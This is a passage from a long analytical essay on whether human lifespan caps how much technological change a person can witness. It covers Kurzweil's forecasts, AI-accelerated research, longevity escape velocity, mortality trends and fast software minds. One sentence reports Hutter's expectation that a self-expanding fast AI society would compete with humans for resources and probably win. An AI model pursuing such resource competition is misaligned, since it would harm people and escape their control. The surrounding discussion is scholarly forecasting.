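| 2000–2100 | 14,800 |

If the rate of change doubles every decade, an 80-year life contains 256 times as much change as one that began 80 years earlier. Of the two Americans compared earlier, the one born in 1945 would have seen 64 times as much change as the one born in 1885. But the absolute gain in output per hour was only about 2.6 times as large in the later American's lifetime.

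The formula gives a total of 14,800 years of progress for the century, not Kurzweil's 20,000. He seems to count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, which gives 20,460 years (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + … + 10 × 1,024). The same method reproduces his claim that a century's worth of progress would take 25 years (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100), whereas the formula gives 30. The difference hardly matters, since he also says that the acceleration is itself speeding up, which would raise all the later totals.

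Most of the change comes late. Long Now's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of one of his talks, gives 10,000 years of progress for the next 90 years and 20,000 for the next 100, so half of the progress comes in the last decade. Similarly, a person who lives from 2000 to 2080 would see half of their lifetime's change after turning 70. The lifetime bound still holds for that person, but it is very loose. The rate of progress in 2080 would be 256 times the 2000 rate, so the bound would be 80 × 256, or about 20,500 years of progress, which is more than five times what they would witness.

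Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He attributes this acceleration to feedback, in which people use each generation of tools to build the next and success attracts more investment. When one method can't be improved much further, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

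### What counts as a year of progress

To add up progress like this, Kurzweil needs a single scale for vaccines, railways and microchips. He uses the "paradigm-shift rate", the rate at which people replace one fundamental technical approach with another. As with Modis's milestones, this works only if the shifts are about equally important. The scale also leads to strange forecasts. If a shift took five years in 2000 and that time halved every decade, a shift would take less than two days by 2100.

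The reply also has strange implications for the past. *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, points out that if progress doubles every ten years, people must have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before 1992. The post concludes that Kurzweil "must be wildly wrong". By the same formula, the years 1900 to 1920, in which people built the first aeroplanes and Einstein worked out relativity, amount to about 15 days of progress at the 2000 rate, and the whole nineteenth century amounts to five days.

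Kurzweil could reply that the doubling time used to be longer, so the formula underestimates progress in the distant past. But if the rate of progress doubled every decade during the twentieth century, the rate in 1900 was about a thousandth of the rate in 2000. Even 10,000 years at the 1900 rate would then add less than ten years of progress at the 2000 rate, so everything from the first farms to the telephone would still count for less than the 1990s and early 2000s together.

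In Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*, he forecasts that the next 25 years will bring four times as much progress as the whole twentieth century. Counted from his 2001 essay, those 25 years ended in January 2026. Progress fell far short of the forecast on the measures used earlier. US life expectancy rose by about 30 years in the twentieth century and by about two years in the quarter-century since. By Gordon's growth rates, output per hour has risen about half as much in absolute terms since 2000 as it did in the whole twentieth century. Computing per dollar has grown enormously, but that doesn't show that progress in other areas has kept up.

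His more specific predictions did somewhat better. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls a 2003 conference at which James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, said that in 50 years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil expected such drugs in five to ten years. US regulators approved the first highly effective weight-loss drug of the current generation in 2021, 18 years after the conference, although it works mainly by making people want to eat less. In another debate, a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating devices built from molecular fragments were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress, but he expected progress to accelerate enough to produce them in 25 years, and nobody has built one yet.

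So the figure of 20,000 years deserves little weight, but the reply to the lifetime bound doesn't depend on it. If the rate of progress rose tenfold for just a decade or two, people living through it would see much more change than past generations did.

### Why AI might raise the rate

Kurzweil also gives a reason that doesn't depend on the trend to expect faster progress. He imagines a thousand scientists who are a thousand times as intelligent as today's and think a thousand times as fast. He says of them, "One year would be like a millennium." They would use some of that time to make themselves more intelligent still, in a version of Good's intelligence explosion.

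Whether such a loop speeds up or dies out depends on how hard each improvement is to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed amount of computing power. Progress accelerates if every doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles their productivity, and the acceleration fades if it less than doubles it. For example, if each doubling of research makes them 2.3 times as productive, each further doubling of their productivity takes 11% less time than the last. If it makes them only 1.7 times as productive, each doubling of productivity takes about 24% longer than the last.

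MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, report that in several kinds of software, doubling research effort has generally more than doubled performance. They put the chance of an accelerating feedback loop in AI software at roughly even. They expect any such loop to level off eventually, though perhaps only after AI software has become far more efficient than the human brain. Their main estimate of future progress doesn't depend on this loop.

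### A century in a decade

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a more limited forecast than Kurzweil's. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicts such AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, and calls this the "compressed 21st century".

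He starts from the claim that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as genome sequencing, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks a much larger supply of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

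This is an informed guess, as Amodei says. The delay with CRISPR is also easier to see in hindsight. In the 1980s it was one of many oddities in bacteria, and a cleverer researcher would still have had to find out which were useful.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion for technology as a whole and spell out more of the steps. They measure research effort by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The effort that AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold and better software gets about ten times as much work out of the same computing power.

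As long as AI does little of the world's research, this growth has little effect on overall progress. That changes once AI can do as much research as all human researchers together, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within 20 years. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort then grows only fivefold a year, because power shortages have stopped training runs from getting bigger and the software loop never takes off. Even at that rate, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in ten years.

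They then estimate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to fit a century of progress into that decade. Their model allows for discoveries getting harder over time and for large numbers of researchers duplicating one another's work.

A simplified calculation shows where a number of this size comes from. Suppose that reaching a given level of technology always takes the same total amount of research. If human effort grows by 4% a year, people will do about 1,260 times as much research in the next century as they do this year. To fit that research into ten years, research effort would have to grow about 850-fold from its present level over the decade. A ten-million-fold increase would produce about 316 years of progress in the decade, consistent with MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of more than 300.

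Suppose researchers duplicated more of each other's work, so that 100 times as many got only ten times as much done. A century of progress in a decade would then require about a 25,000-fold increase in research effort, but the conservative scenario would still produce about 220 years of progress. The estimate therefore depends much more on whether AI can replace human researchers, and keep improving afterwards, than on the exact returns to research.

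Research also needs laboratories and experiments. To allow for these, MacAskill and Moorhouse round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and multiply it by ten. They expect far more growth than the resulting 10,000-fold even in the conservative scenario, although they give that growth as ten-million-fold in one place and ten-billion-fold in another. This allowance is the weakest step, because if a field has to wait for experiments, a thousand times more thinking may not make up for the delay. A fixed multiple of extra thinking may therefore be the wrong kind of allowance.

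### What AI can do and what people notice

In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse cited evidence that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, they expected AI to handle many month-long tasks within three to six years. The trend has since sped up. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and tracks the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

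METR's estimates run from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in spring 2026. A working month is about ten times as long as 16 hours. If the trend continued, models would reach a working month about ten months after that test at the recent pace, or about two years after it at the older pace.

METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how long a task the latest models can complete. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. And success half the time may not be enough for work in which one mistake ruins the result.

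Another of MacAskill and Moorhouse's indicators now looks less reliable. They noted that AI systems could solve more than 70% of a benchmark of real software problems. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes their scores too high. It also checked problems that models often failed and found that most had tests that rejected correct answers, which makes the scores too low.

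Even a perfect measure of what AI can do wouldn't measure change in people's lives. Carollo and colleagues found that AI has had only a small effect on US productivity so far. That could be because AI isn't yet capable enough to replace researchers, or because firms are slow to reorganise around it. But the finding is equally consistent with permanent bottlenecks, so it can't settle whether progress will accelerate in the next few decades.

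### Whether research gets too hard

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes that an intelligence explosion will quickly make AI hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. For example, in a model by Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity after 18. Thorstad thinks that a claim this extraordinary needs strong evidence, and that its defenders haven't supplied it.

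Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of their research fell 18-fold. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because once researchers of any kind have made the easy discoveries, only hard ones are left.

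He applies this to an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who claims that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example is Alan Turing, who was somewhat more capable than the average person and designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad seems right to reply that one case from the beginning of computing, when discoveries were easiest, can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement.

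But diminishing returns don't by themselves prevent a century of progress in a decade. Under Moore's law, each improvement in chips took more work than the last, yet chips improved exponentially for more than 40 years because the industry kept putting more people and money into research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply far more research effort in the same way. Diminishing returns do lower the most extreme forecasts. In their aggressive scenario, research effort grows ten million times as much as in the conservative one, but the simplified calculation above gives about 700 years of progress in the decade, only a little more than twice as much as in the conservative scenario.

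Thorstad also doubts that more computing power makes machines proportionately more intelligent. Transistor counts on the best chips rose 33-million-fold from 1972 to 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains. He asks defenders of the singularity to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially.

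The task lengths that METR began publishing after his article are perhaps the best candidate, and they have grown exponentially for several years. A sceptic can object that the tasks are well defined and easy to score, unlike much real research, and that completing a task twice as long doesn't require twice as much intelligence. But witnessed change depends more on what AI systems get done than on how intelligent they are, so task length seems a more relevant measure than a chess rating.

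### Experiments, factories and regulators

A process can't go faster than its slowest necessary step. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can speed up without limit and the rest can't speed up at all. The whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. Research projects like this could make a century of progress in a decade only if unavoidable waiting took up no more than a tenth of their time today. If waiting took up a fifth, the same progress would take at least 20 years.

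In medicine, design can take up a small share of the time needed to develop a product. Moderna settled the design of its COVID vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and US regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. A cleverer designer could have saved at most two days. But the quick design relied on decades of earlier research, which better researchers might well have finished sooner.

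Amodei replies that many projects can run at once. A five-year trial delays one drug by five years but doesn't limit how many other drugs can be in trials at the same time. He also thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. A drug that clearly worked would need a smaller trial and win approval faster. This reply is persuasive for separate projects but less so where each experiment depends on the result of the last, as Amodei accepts. Running many projects at once would also eventually lead to shortages of patients, laboratories and money.

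MacAskill and Moorhouse add that overall progress is an average across fields, so a slow field can't hold everything back. They think a century of progress could fit into a decade even with no progress in medicine or particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and simulation moved fast enough. They may be right about total progress, but the total is then less relevant to how much change a person can witness in a lifetime. A person who lived through a century's worth of new theorems in ten years, while hospitals, houses and trains stayed the same, would have witnessed much less change than Nordmann's grandmother did.

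Physical change on her scale would need factories, power plants and machines. Thorstad notes that mining materials, building semiconductor plants and generating energy all take time, and that a single slow process could delay the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse think robots could eventually build more robots and factories without human labour, so that industry would grow much faster than it ever has. They admit that people would have to build the first capable robots, so growth would start fairly gradually.

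People and institutions would also have to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and less than seven months would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first bomb test. If technology alone had sped up, they say, it would have been as if everyone were awake for just one hour and 40 minutes a day. They use this to argue for preparing in advance, but it also suggests that governments unable to keep up may decide to slow progress down.

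*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints seem more binding than Amodei allows. Amodei acknowledges many of the same constraints, and cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but were held back by regulation or misplaced fear. He thinks intelligence would find ways around such obstacles over time, for example by improving the system of clinical trials. The two disagree mainly about how long this would take, and Amodei's essay gives no way to calculate it.

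Amodei doesn't expect an explosion within days. In a footnote quoted in LessWrong's *Dario Amodei: Machines of Loving Grace*, he accepts that AI will probably help build more powerful AI, but says factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the effect.

### What history already predicts

The economist Robin Hanson agrees with Chalmers that machines will probably become far more capable than people, but thinks the argument about self-improvement adds little, because historical trends, if they continue, would produce such machines within a few centuries anyway. If a new era sped up growth as much as farming and industry did, the economy would double every few months or less, instead of every 15 years. He thinks such an era, if it is coming, should start within about a century.

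This partly answers Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence. Growth has already become many times faster at least twice, so a third jump would be less surprising than it seems to people living in the industrial era. But two jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and Hanson himself says that historical trends need not continue. He also predicts faster growth in the capacities of civilisation as a whole, which doesn't require any single machine to become thousands of times as intelligent as a person.

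The timing is also less certain than the size of the jump. Farming and industry both took much longer than one lifetime to spread around the world. If a new era spread as slowly, many people alive at its start would see only the early stages. An economy based on software might spread much faster, but that conclusion comes from the argument about AI, not from the historical pattern.

### How high a ceiling each side accepts

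These forecasts imply very different maximum rates, which the table gives in years of ordinary progress per calendar year. Kurzweil's figures come from his trend for 2000–2080. The other figures are based on an assumed 80-year life with one fast decade and 70 ordinary years.

| Forecast | Average rate in the fastest decade | Change witnessed in 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, for biology and medicine only | 10 | 170 |
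| MacAskill and Moorhouse, a century in a decade | 10 | 170 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, conservative scenario | About 30 | About 370 |
| Hanson, if the economy doubled every three months | 60 | 670 |
| Kurzweil | About 185 | 3,680 |

The rows measure different things, so they can't show who is right. But they show that a century of progress in a decade is modest compared with Kurzweil's forecast. Someone whose 80 years included such a decade would see about twice as much change as someone who lived 80 ordinary years.

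Amodei might accept a much higher ceiling on the rate of progress than his main forecast implies. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, or 100 to 200 years of progress per calendar year, yet he very much doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year. These views are consistent because he thinks experiments and hardware impose a minimum delay. Such a delay doesn't limit how much progress can arrive once it has passed. If no drug can reach patients in less than a year, nobody will witness a cure developed in a week, but any number of cures could arrive together at the end of the year.

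Thorstad and Marginal Revolution give no figure for the highest possible rate of progress. Thorstad argues that growth will slow before machines become vastly more intelligent than people, and says that weaker economic claims, though contentious, deserve serious consideration. To rule out even the 170-year life in the table, a critic would have to show that progress can't average more than about 2.1 times its recent rate over 80 years, an argument neither source makes.

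## Longer lives and faster minds

The totals so far assume a life of about 80 years, lived at ordinary human speed. Some people who expect a singularity reject that assumption. They think medicine will soon lengthen lives, perhaps indefinitely, or that minds running on computers will fit many years of experience into one calendar year.

### Longevity escape velocity

*Longevity escape velocity* is a state in which medicine adds more than one year to people's remaining life expectancy each year. People would still get older, but they could expect to have more time left as each year passed.

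Even without medical progress, a person's remaining life expectancy falls by less than a year for each year they age. 24tv.ua's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*, a Ukrainian news report, gives figures from the US Social Security Administration. A man of 60 can expect another 21.79 years and a man of 61 another 21.04. The difference is only nine months because the average at 60 includes men who die before reaching 61.

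The table tracks the remaining life expectancy of a 60-year-old man, starting at 22 years. It assumes that each year he lives reduces this by nine months, and that medicine adds three months in the first year, six in the second, and so on.

| Age | Added by medicine in the past year | Years left | Expected age at death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | | 22 | 82 |
| 61 | 3 months | 21.5 | 82.5 |
| 62 | 6 months | 21.25 | 83.25 |
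| 63 | 9 months | 21.25 | 84.25 |
| 64 | 12 months | 21.5 | 85.5 |
| 65 | 15 months | 22 | 87 |

His remaining time stops shrinking once medicine adds nine months a year, and at 65 he has as long to live as he had at 60. In the last row, he passes the usual threshold of a full year added per year.

The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, defines the threshold by death rates instead. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by about 10% a year, a person's risk would stay the same as they aged. Someone with a 1% risk of dying at 60 would normally face a risk of almost 7% at 80, but at escape velocity it would still be 1%, and half of such people would live at least another 69 years. De Grey complains that economists writing about longer lives didn't consider death rates falling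 by more than 2% a year.

De Grey expects lifespans to lengthen in steps. A first generation of therapies that repaired the damage of ageing might add 30% to healthy life. That would give its users about 20 more years to wait for a second generation, which would add another 30%. Most people who were already frail when the first therapies arrived would die before the next ones, while people slightly younger would never become frail. He therefore thinks the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150.

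In 2004 Aubrey de Grey thought effective therapies for ageing were at least 25 years away and possibly 100. He also thought researchers could probably treble the remaining lifespan of mice already two-thirds of the way through their lives within ten years. Nobody has done this, though his forecast assumed funding of perhaps $100 million a year. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance of reaching longevity escape velocity by 2036.

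Kurzweil's dates are earlier, and he has already pushed them back. According to the book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace*, he claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of 40. In 2024 he said that diligent people would reach escape velocity by 2029. Business Today's *Could today's 40 year olds live forever?* reports that by June 2026 the date was 2032, and that medicine currently gives back about five months of life for each year that passes. He expects AI to make up the rest. In The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?*, he predicts that by 2030 computers will generate millions of possible treatments and test them on simulated humans.

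Even if he were right, nobody could be sure of it in 2032, because remaining life expectancy is a prediction. To confirm that a treatment adds 20 years, researchers would have to wait to see whether people lived that much longer.

Kurzweil's version is also circular as a reply to the lifetime bound. In a passage that Gander quotes in *When Twilight Becomes Sunrise*, he says that people need to live until research adds a year of life every year, which will give nanomedicine time to do the rest. A 60-year-old with 22 years left therefore needs medical progress to speed up enormously within that time. Kurzweil expects this because he expects progress in general to accelerate. But a critic who doubts that so much change can fit into an ordinary lifetime will also doubt the medical part of it. Longer lives might let people see much more change once the acceleration was under way, but they give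 no reason to think it will start in time.

De Grey's version is less vulnerable to this objection because it needs only one field to keep advancing. It still requires the first therapies to arrive before the person dies.

### What the mortality figures show

Gains in life expectancy have been slowing. In 2024 the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues published a study of mortality from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, as well as Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy in the eight countries and Hong Kong rose by an average of 6.5 years, or about 2.7 months a year, but the gains mostly shrank over time. Olshansky has called escape velocity "voodoo demography", and he and his colleagues concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can slow ageing itself.

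*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions of Western Europe. Until the mid-2000s, life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–2019 the gains had fallen to 55 and 35 days. Gains slowed less in the regions where people live longest. The highest male life expectancy in any region rose by 96 days a year in the 2010s, which was faster than in the 1990s but still only about a quarter of a year per year. This suggests that Western Europe as a whole hasn't run into a biological limit.

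Both studies use life expectancy for a given calendar year, which combines the death rates of people of all ages in that year. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, instead estimated how long people born in each year will live in 23 rich countries. For people born from 1900 to 1938, average lifespan in the longest-lived country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to an average of 100. Using six forecasting methods, they projected that the gain would be 37% to 52% smaller for people born from 1939 to 2000, and that people born in any of those years would live to an average of less than 100.

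A gain of 0.46 years is about five and a half months, slightly more than Kurzweil says medicine now gives back each year. But the gain is between people born a year apart, so it isn't time added to any one person's life.

These forecasts project past trends in mortality, so they can't rule out a breakthrough. The slowdown also doesn't show that medicine for the old has stalled. In Andrade and colleagues' breakdown for Switzerland, more than half of the slowdown came from children under five, whose death rate is now so low that it can't fall much further. People over 60 accounted for only 5%. Olshansky and de Grey agree that much longer lives would require treatments for ageing itself, but they disagree about whether such treatments are near. The mortality figures show no sign of them yet.

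### Whether there is a maximum age

In 2016 Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg started a dispute by arguing that human lifespan has a natural limit. The age of the oldest person to die each year had stopped rising in the 1990s, and they thought it very unlikely that anyone would live past 125.

Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, replied that the result came from rounding errors and wrong values in the calculations, and that the limit has been rising. Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, objected that the methods couldn't distinguish a finite limit from an infinite one. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, reanalysed the data and found that the risk of dying seems to stop rising after age 109. Most of their estimates showed no upper limit, and if there is one, it is probably above about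 130.

Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018), in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, argued that even if no age is strictly impossible, hardly anyone will live far past 120. If half of all people aged 110 or over die each year, which is roughly the current rate at 110, about one in a thousand of those who reach 110 will reach 120, and one in a million will reach 130.

Both sides could therefore be right. A practical limit of about 120 years is enough for the lifetime bound, since almost no one would live longer.

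The records behind the dispute may also be unreliable. *Red zones* reports a later analysis by Newman in which the introduction of birth certificates in the United States was associated with an 80% fall in recorded cases of people reaching 110. This suggests that many earlier cases were errors or fraud.

A newer result uses data on many more people than the oldest few. Where death rates among young adults are high, they usually rise more slowly with age, so the rates of different populations converge in old age. *The Compensation Effect of Mortality* (Gavrilova and Gavrilov, 2025) found that in industrialised countries they converge at 95 to 100 years, about the same age as in estimates from more than three decades earlier. Medicine seems to have helped many more people reach old age without doing much to raise the age at which death rates converge.

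### What a longer life would change

The lifetime bound rises in proportion to lifespan. How far it could rise depends on what would still kill people. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues, 2026) models people who never age and whose risk of death stays at that of a Swiss 30-year-old. Half of them would still die within 1,759 years from accidents, infections and other causes.

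The researchers then added back somatic mutations, the errors that build up in the DNA of body cells. The body can't readily replace most of its nerve and heart muscle cells, so it eventually loses too many of them. Half of the people in this model died by an age of 146 to 194, depending on assumptions such as how many cells an organ can lose before it fails. If those assumptions are right, curing everything else about ageing would only roughly double the lifetime bound.

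The bound would disappear only if life were endless or the rate of change grew without limit. Endless life wouldn't be enough if change died out, because even someone who lived forever would see only a finite total. Exponential growth wouldn't be enough for anyone with a finite lifespan either.

In a population whose members never aged, a few people would live for an extremely long time. If growth of 2% a year could continue forever, change would accumulate faster than the survivors died off, so the average change witnessed would be infinite even though each person saw a finite amount. Physical limits would presumably prevent this, but about 4% of these people would live through the 8,200 years before growth reached the limit Karnofsky describes.

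Longer lives could also slow the change that people hope to see. In the earlier example of cohort turnover, a new view takes 30 years to reach a majority. If people lived to 150 instead of 80, it would take 65 years. In Efimov and colleagues' ageless population, with just enough births to replace the dead, it would take 1,759 years.

These delays depend on adults never changing their minds, but the evidence on smartphones and same-sex marriage shows that they often do. Longer lives would probably delay change most where people hold power until they die or choose to leave. A court whose judges served for life could keep the same majority for centuries, although fixed terms could prevent that.

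### Faster minds

A person whose mind ran faster could also experience more years in the same calendar time. Hutter imagines a society of software minds, which might begin with uploads (copies of human brains running on computers). He compares how a singularity would seem to these insiders and to ordinary humans watching from outside.

A mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human one has 80 years of experience in 80 / 1,000 = 0.08 calendar years, or about 29 days. If everything around it speeds up equally, its society might still produce r units of change in each year that its members experience, which is 1,000r per calendar year. A member who lives for 80 experienced years would then witness 1,000r × 0.08 = 80r, the same as before the speed-up. Hutter points out that the insiders wouldn't notice the speed-up unless they could look out at the ordinary world, which would seem to have slowed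 down.

The amount of change a mind sees depends on its speed relative to its surroundings. The table shows how much change occurs during 80 years of experience, measured in years at today's pace.

| Speed of the mind | Calendar time | World at ordinary speed | World 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of human speed | 800 years | 800 | 800,000 |
| Human speed | 80 years | 80 | 80,000 |
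| 1,000 times human speed | 29 days | 0.08 | 80 |

A mind would therefore see more change in a lifetime of experience if it ran slowly. Hutter likewise says that fast minds would experience slower social progress than slow ones.

Fast minds that depended on the physical world might find their lives rather uneventful. A week-long laboratory experiment would feel to them like 19 years. Mathematics, software and art could still advance at a normal pace for them, but anything that needed a new factory would advance very slowly.

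The difference between the two viewpoints is greatest in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, in which AI researchers fit infinitely many doublings of computer speed into four calendar years. Each doubling still takes the researchers two subjective years. A researcher who lived for 80 subjective years would see 40 doublings and die about a tenth of a millisecond before the four calendar years ended. Researchers would need endless lives to reach the singularity, while a human outside would only need to live another four years.

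But the human might not understand it. Hutter thinks outsiders could record the fast society and study it in slow motion for a while, but would fall further behind. At 1,000 times human speed, replaying one day at a pace people could follow would take 2.7 years. Eventually the society would be too fast to record. It might also look like noise, because efficient computers would compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks random to anyone who doesn't know the code.

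This assumes that the fast society stays within a fixed amount of matter. If it kept converting more matter into computers, Hutter expects it to compete with humans for resources and probably win, so there might be no outsiders left to watch. He adds that if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are already close to it, insiders would differ from outsiders mainly in speed and information, and slow-motion recordings would make sense to outsiders. He thinks it unlikely that humans are so close.

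Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes such a society in detail. Its "ems" are emulations of particular human brains. Hanson expects a typical em to run about 1,000 times as fast as a human, the em economy to double roughly every month, and the whole era to last perhaps a year or two of calendar time before something else replaces it. In two calendar years, a typical em would experience 2,000 years, or 25 lifetimes of 80 years.

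An ordinary human who lived through those two years would see the economy double 24 times, growing almost 17-million-fold. The same growth could feel slow to the ems producing it. A typical em would experience each month as 83 years, so it would see the economy roughly double in its lifetime, which is less growth than most people alive today will see. Even if the economy doubled every week, another possibility Hutter mentions from Hanson's work, a doubling would take 19 years of an em's experience, slightly longer than the 15 years it takes now.

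### What counts as witnessing

Whether the human outside witnesses those 24 doublings depends on what witnessing requires. So far the lifetime bound has used the simplest requirement, being alive while the change happens. Oddly, someone who falls into a coma in 2030 and wakes in 2040 would then have witnessed all the upheaval in between, although they noticed none of it at the time.

Comparing the world before and after a change must count for something as a way of witnessing it. A stricter standard would count only what people notice as it happens, which would limit them to their waking life, about 53 of every 80 years for someone who sleeps eight hours a night. But people hear in the morning what happened overnight, and nobody thinks they have missed a third of the history of their time. The sleeper, much like Urban's visitor from 1750, can also compare before and after, perhaps more vividly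 than people who got used to each change.

If witnessing a change only requires comparing the world before it with the world after, a human lifespan doesn't limit how much change a person can witness. A person might live for 60 years, spend 200 years in a preserved state and then live for another 20 after doctors revive them, though nobody can do this yet. If the economy grows by 2% a year throughout, it grows 3.3-fold during their first 60 years of life and 1.5-fold during their last 20, or 4.9-fold in all, the same as in any other 80-year life. But between their birth and their final death it grows 256-fold, and unlike a historian, they know both worlds from their own experience. On this reading, the amount of change they can witness depends on how much the two worlds differ, and living longer matters only if it increases that difference.

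The humans outside Hutter's fast society are alive, awake and able to compare, but they can't understand what they see. If witnessing a change requires understanding it, the human mind sets the limit. Suppose a person can take in at most U units of change a year. In a life of L years, they can witness at most U × L, however fast the world changes. This version of the lifetime bound is much easier to defend than the original, because it limits only what a person can witness, not how much the world can change. Someone who spent an 80-year life watching recordings of the fast society at a pace they could follow would get through 29 days of its history.

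The height of this ceiling depends on how much understanding witnessing requires. Hardly anyone could explain how a smartphone works, but we would still say that many people witnessed its arrival. It seems enough to know roughly what a new thing does and how it has changed people's lives. By that standard, a human could witness an economy growing 17-million-fold if the results reached them as cures, houses and machines they could use, but not if the growth consisted of computers exchanging data that meant nothing to them.

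Very long lives would raise a similar question about memory. A person of 1,000 might have understood each change as it happened but since forgotten most of them. If they could remember only the last 80 years, then at 2% annual growth they would remember a 4.9-fold rise, the same as an ordinary 80-year-old. They could learn about their first 900 years from their old diaries, but much as a historian would.

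## What the argument implies for singularity forecasts

A critic of singularity forecasts can argue that no one has ever lived through so much change, so no one alive today will. Some critics also say that forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes because they want to witness the singularity. Many people who expect a singularity assume that people now living will see it.

### Whether past lives are a guide

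Nobody has yet lived through a singularity, or even through a decade with a century's worth of ordinary progress. Concluding from this that nobody now alive will do so assumes that future rates of change will resemble past ones. This is ordinary induction and deserves some weight, but how much depends on which part of the past we use as evidence.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has failed to happen in n trials and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). The last 50,000 years contain 625 lifetimes of 80 years, which gives a chance of about 0.2% for the next one. Counting only the lifetimes since the Industrial Revolution began, about three, gives 20%, and counting only the one since the first electronic computers gives 33%. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about where to start counting, which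 the rule doesn't specify. Someone who thinks computers changed what is possible will give little weight to the 624 lifetimes before them.

The same kind of induction has failed before. By Hanson's estimates, the economy grew by about 6% per lifetime in the farming era. In 1750, after roughly 10,000 years of farming, or 125 lifetimes of slow growth, Laplace's rule would have given less than a 1% chance that the next lifetime would be any different. But the world economy more than doubled during the lives of people born in 1820.

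The record of past lives would also look the same whether a singularity was near or far off, because no event appears in the record before it first happens. The record is still evidence against an event that had a high chance of happening in every past lifetime, but it is much weaker evidence against one that became possible only recently.

The length of a human life adds nothing to this argument. Replacing "no life has contained such change" with "no 80-year period has contained such change" alters neither the evidence nor the conclusion. The argument is about rates of change, and it must be weighed against the reasons for expecting AI to raise them.

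### Whether forecasters choose dates they will live to see

The suspicion that forecasters place the singularity within their own lifetimes is called the Maes-Garreau law. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she compared the dates people had publicly predicted for this technology with the years they would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the dates matched in every case.

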